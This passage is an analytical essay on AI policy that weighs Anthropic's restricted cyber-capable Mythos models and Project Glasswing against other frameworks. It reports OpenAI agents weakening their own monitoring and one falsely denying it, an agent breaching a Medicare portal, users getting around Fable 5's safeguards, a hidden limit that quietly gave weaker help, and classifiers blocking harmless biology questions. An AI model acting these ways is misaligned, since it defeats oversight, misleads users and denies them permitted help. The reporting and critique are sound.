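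The aim is easier to defend as a question about a particular product: which workers can do more with it, and which can their employer now do without? Data on use can help answer this, for example by comparing occupations where people hand work to Claude with those where they work with it. But the same model is used in both ways, so redesigning it would not be enough, and much depends on the terms on which an employer introduces it.

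### Bargaining over the terms

Hollywood's writers won some of those terms in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the agreement that followed, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer can choose to use it if the studio agrees. A studio must tell a writer if any material it gives them was generated by AI. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary or source material. Otherwise, a studio could have had AI write a bad first draft and paid a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts.

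In the agreement, the writers accepted AI and bargained over how to divide the gains from it, much as a union at a factory with record/playback might have bargained over who made the recordings. The agreement ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over the same terms again within three years, with much better AI on the market.

Screen actors went on strike that year and won a requirement that studios get a performer's consent and pay them when making a digital copy of them. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until the summer of 2025 and won similar protections. They can also suspend their consent to new uses of a digital replica during a strike. McCormick used machines that ordinary labourers could run to help get rid of his moulders' union, and the right to suspend consent is meant to stop a games company from doing something similar with digital copies of the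 strikers.

These unions had unusual power because their members were hard to replace, so a strike could halt much of the industry's production, as the moulders' strike halted McCormick's factory. Today only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and most customer-support staff and office clerks, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, do not.

Union agreements also protect people who already have jobs, while the clearest losses so far are among people who haven't been hired, such as graduates looking for a first job, who have no employer to bargain with. A compensation fund would struggle to identify these people, because nobody can say which applicant would have got a job that a company decided not to create. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full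 employment instead of relying on cash payments, and to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that when employers compete for staff, workers can demand better pay and conditions. Such a policy would help people whether AI, remote work or interest rates had kept them out of work.

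## How do the three comparisons judge the same system, and what do they miss?

In 2026 a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, raised the concerns of regulators, arms inspectors and trade unions, who usually deal with different machines. It could find flaws in the software that almost everyone relies on, use them to break into computers, and do in days what had taken skilled people months.

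### What Anthropic did

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

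An outside tester, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirmed part of this. It set the model a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, in three attempts out of ten. But nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell how it would do against a well-defended target.

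*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was much less sure about finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily checked software that moves data between computers, Mythos found one minor flaw.

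On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to members of Glasswing, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

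### Infrastructure: who had to wait?

The flaws were in software that banks, hospitals and governments use every day, but Anthropic chose who could look for them with the best tool. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA, the US agency that helps power plants and banks defend against hackers, had no access, although the National Security Agency did (Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Companies that supply the control systems for water, energy and transport also complained about being left out (Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026)).

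European officials met Anthropic four or five times and flew to San Francisco before the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos at the end of May. EU law gave them no power to demand it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral had begun to develop an alternative. The American bank JPMorganChase had been a partner from the first day, so it could check its systems weeks before a European competitor. Rules requiring equal terms for customers are meant to prevent this kind of advantage.

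David Mussington, a former CISA official, says in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that "Project Glasswing protects the protected." He means that the partners already had excellent security teams, while small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals had neither such teams nor access to the model.

This is right about who needed help most, but access to the model is only one way of getting it. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. That leaves out people who depend on software that no partner maintains, such as the controller on an old water pump. Even with access, they would need someone to run the model, decide which flaws matter and repair equipment that can't easily be taken out of service. A shared security team might help a small utility more than access to the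 model would.

Anthropic did widen the list in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It said that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. The White House had contributed to the delay by opposing an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. That is closer to a utility's duty to serve than a private list of partners, although Anthropic still sets the conditions and judges the applications.

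### Weapon: what did the restriction buy?

Someone who sees Mythos as a weapon asks who might misuse it, and finds it sensible to restrict access to a short list. The software developer Simon Willison thought so on the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). But the restriction could only help temporarily, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

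Mussington doubts that restricting Mythos achieved much. He cites researchers who connected several copies of an ordinary open-weight model with a coordinating program and found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Attackers could do the same without Anthropic's permission. But his example is mainly about finding flaws, where Epoch AI also doubted that Mythos was far ahead. Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, so the example is weaker evidence against restricting it.

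A few people who weren't on the list, members of a private online forum, also began using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for hacking. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating access through a contractor's systems. A company can cut off that kind of access, which it couldn't do if somebody had stolen the weights, but someone who wanted to rob a bank could have got in the same way.

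A head start helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and Anthropic said in its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the limit was now how fast people could check, report and repair them. By early June it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had fixed 97, or 6 per cent, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs take time, and this count may leave out what the partners fixed in their own products. The security expert Bruce Schneier still thought the data looked odd, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

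The June order took the comparison with weapons literally by treating a commercial product as a controlled export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several flaws. Anthropic then tried the same thing with other models. Less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the single exploit in the report. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details to compare with its account. If its account is correct, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't already get. The order did take Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Glasswing. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, but foreign partners waited longer.

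The government and Anthropic agreed that somebody should control the model but disagreed about who. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the head of Anthropic "shouldn't have sole decision-making over what we do" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Anthropic replied to the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

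### Labour-saving machine: who has the extra work?

Searching software for flaws used to require rare and expensive experts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company taking part in Glasswing, said that the newest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months.

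The remaining work is checking and repairing, and much of it falls on the maintainers of open-source software. Glasswing reported 530 serious flaws to them in about a month, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*. Like the sorters on the tomato harvester, they have to keep up with whatever the machine delivers. But the growers paid the sorters, while many of the maintainers are volunteers, and companies that build products on free software gain from every repair.

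Anthropic's spending reflected the same imbalance, with up to $100 million for use of the model, which helps people find more flaws, and $4 million for organisations that support open-source maintainers. Mythos may also have saved maintainers some time. Epoch AI thinks its main practical advantage in searching is that it raises fewer false alarms about flaws and assesses their severity more accurately. Many partners now also use it to write repairs, so AI may take over some of the maintainers' work, as the electric eye took over sorting. Cheaper searching could also increase demand for security experts, and it is too early to say whether companies will employ fewer of them.

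### Where the remedies conflict

Each comparison leads to a reasonable complaint and a remedy, but each remedy makes at least one of the other problems worse.

| Comparison | Complaint | Remedy | What it costs by the other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Small utilities and European agencies waited while large American firms had the model | Serve every qualified defender on published terms | More accounts for an attacker to steal, and more reports for maintainers to deal with |
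| Weapon | Outsiders got in on the first day, and safeguards can fail | Keep the list short and be ready to withdraw the model | Weaker defenders stay exposed, and a few firms keep the savings |
| Labour-saving machine | Finders save time while maintainers get more work | Pay maintainers, and report flaws no faster than they can repair them | Serious flaws stay open longer |

Open access and restriction conflicted most directly over AI research itself. Fable 5's 319-page safety document disclosed in one paragraph that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building the most advanced AI systems, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and said it would avoid helping the developers most likely to break its rules. This is a non-proliferation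 argument, but to anyone who regards the model as infrastructure, Anthropic is a supplier secretly giving its competitors worse service. Jeremy Howard, who heads an AI research group, objected that Anthropic could still use the full model to advance its own research.

Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limit visible, but kept it. Keeping Mythos off the market had at least reduced Anthropic's own sales, whereas the limit on AI research would mostly hurt its rivals. The developer Ronacher complains that Anthropic trained its models on public works, yet blocks open-source developers who try to learn from those models.

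Limiting tasks instead of customers eases the conflict. Anyone can buy Fable, and classifiers block the dangerous uses. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions. But classifiers often can't tell a defender from an attacker, so Anthropic made them strict enough to stop many harmless requests too, and after the June order they stopped more. For a time they sent most questions about biology to the older model, which was little use to someone working on a cancer drug. Anthropic also began to watch customers more closely, keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch attacks.

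### When nobody gave the order

The three comparisons concern who gets the technology, who misuses it and whose work it replaces. They rest on the assumption that the technology does nothing until a person uses it. A bridge stays where it is, and a harvester cuts the row its driver steers it along. But an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, and it sometimes chooses steps that its users or makers have forbidden.

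By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless "over-persistence" but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

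OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so we can't tell from the number of cases how often this happens. A sceptic who calls them ordinary malfunctions, like a harvester ruining a row, overlooks that the agents seem to have pursued their tasks competently, though by forbidden means. Monitoring is part of how authority is arranged in a laboratory, because it lets staff see what an agent does and stop it. An agent that weakens monitoring therefore changes who is in charge, although nobody has decided on the change.

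Winner's approach still accounts for part of this. People chose to give the agent access to the network and to let it act without approval at each step, and they could have chosen otherwise. But the approach doesn't account for the particular step the agent took, which no designer planned and no user ordered. Vetting customers doesn't prevent such steps. Glasswing's members may all be trustworthy, but we still wouldn't know what a model with Mythos's abilities would do if it exceeded their instructions.

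### Values on paper

AI companies also write down what they want their models to value. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and under human oversight.

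This is close to politics in Winner's sense, because the document ranks whose wishes prevail, putting OpenAI's boundaries before any customer's instructions. OpenAI's stated intentions are public, while historians still argue over what Robert Moses intended.

A company's written intentions are only part of a model's design. *From Bias to Positionality* distinguishes the position of a model's makers, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model shows. Company documents are mainly evidence of the intended behaviour. They reveal less about commercial motives, and OpenAI's 19 cases show how far a model's behaviour can depart from what the documents describe. OpenAI has also dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. That may produce better answers, but outsiders can more easily check whether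 a model follows a specific rule than whether it uses good judgement.

Winner thought that early technical decisions deserve the scrutiny people give to new laws. The Model Spec reads somewhat like a constitution, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it, and users have no vote. Publication does give critics something to work with, which the people who couldn't get to Jones Beach lacked. Critics found Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research within hours because the company had written it down, and they got the secrecy removed almost at once.

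### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet rather than with weapons. Those technologies changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them. Adoption goes only as fast as people and organisations can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

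Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains what happened to Glasswing's 10,000 flaws better than any of the three comparisons. The model found the flaws within weeks, but they were repaired only as fast as the maintainers could work. The account also explains why the safeguards caused trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to know whether a request is part of a crime, so most defences belong elsewhere, such as in the systems that criminals attack. The technique behind the June order consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. They also oppose non-proliferation for AI because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. When Anthropic switched off both models on a Friday evening, every customer lost access at once.

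With Rishi Bommasani, they restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Hacking is in the first group, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. They want institutions to reform, and they think making society more resilient is the most neglected defence.

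The weak point is that attackers can adopt AI without reforming any institutions. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and a night when it can shut its system down to update its defences. Slow adoption may protect office workers from losing their jobs quickly, but it leaves the hospital exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safety engineering to keep AI under control, but it also has to allow for agents that interfere with their own monitoring. Engineers can put the monitoring out of the agent's reach, but few normal technologies have required this.

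### A social technology, and the people it describes

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. It calls all three social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. Each works by simplifying. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, and a census reduces a family to a few boxes on a form. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing into a statistical summary that people can query in ordinary language. Using a language model feels like talking to a machine, but it puts a person in a relationship with everyone who wrote the text.

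The three comparisons leave those writers out. Language models learn partly from code that people wrote, and open-source programmers publish theirs for anyone to read. They may therefore have helped to create Mythos, which then reported hundreds of faults for them to repair. On this view, the argument over Glasswing is also about what AI companies owe the people whose work they condensed.

Simplification can also harm people. A statistical model that does well on average tends to do worse in rare situations, and its output may not show that the situation is rare. Mussington says that models were poor at attacking pumps and turbines because they had been trained on little about the specialised systems that run them. This weakness protected people only briefly. Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment in the first tests, but Epoch AI notes that the version given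 to partners completed it in three attempts out of ten.

The essay rejects the idea that language models are becoming self-motivated agents, and points out that people have long treated bureaucracies and markets as if they had intentions. This is a useful caution about OpenAI's cases, since a government department can also lose a file and deny it without anyone having planned to. But an engineer who has to stop an agent needs to predict what it will do next, and knowing that it has no motives doesn't help much with that. The comparison also obscures the fact that one company owns the Claude models and withdrew two of them, which nobody could do with the price system.

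In the chapter that applies Winner's essay to AI, Williams is concerned with the people these systems judge. One of his examples is a group of word models from the 2010s, which represented words by their associations. They placed "woman" close to "nurse" and "secretary" and far from "doctor" and "CEO" because their training text was full of the same prejudice. Part of the cause was that researchers wanted free examples of natural language. One widely used collection consists of more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, which entered the public domain when the company's fraud came to court. The emails reflect the habits of one company's staff, and some contain slurs and jokes about women.

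This applies Winner's argument about neglect to data, and it covers people whom the three comparisons miss. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program is not a customer refused service, a victim of an attack or a worker replaced by a machine, and she may never know that the program exists. Williams also insists that none of this is inevitable, since people can build the systems with other values.

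Some of his other examples are less convincing. He links the harm that Facebook and Instagram do to girls to Facebook's ancestor, a Harvard site for rating photographs of women. But he says TikTok does similar harm, and TikTok has no such ancestor, so competition for attention is a likelier cause. His view that AI systems are "bullshitters", indifferent to truth and harm, also explains little about Mythos. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, and a model with none of the prejudices he describes could still be dangerous. His evidence about word associations comes from much simpler systems than today's. Companies adjust current models heavily after the first stage of training, so the only way to know whether a particular model still ranks women below men for a job is to test it.
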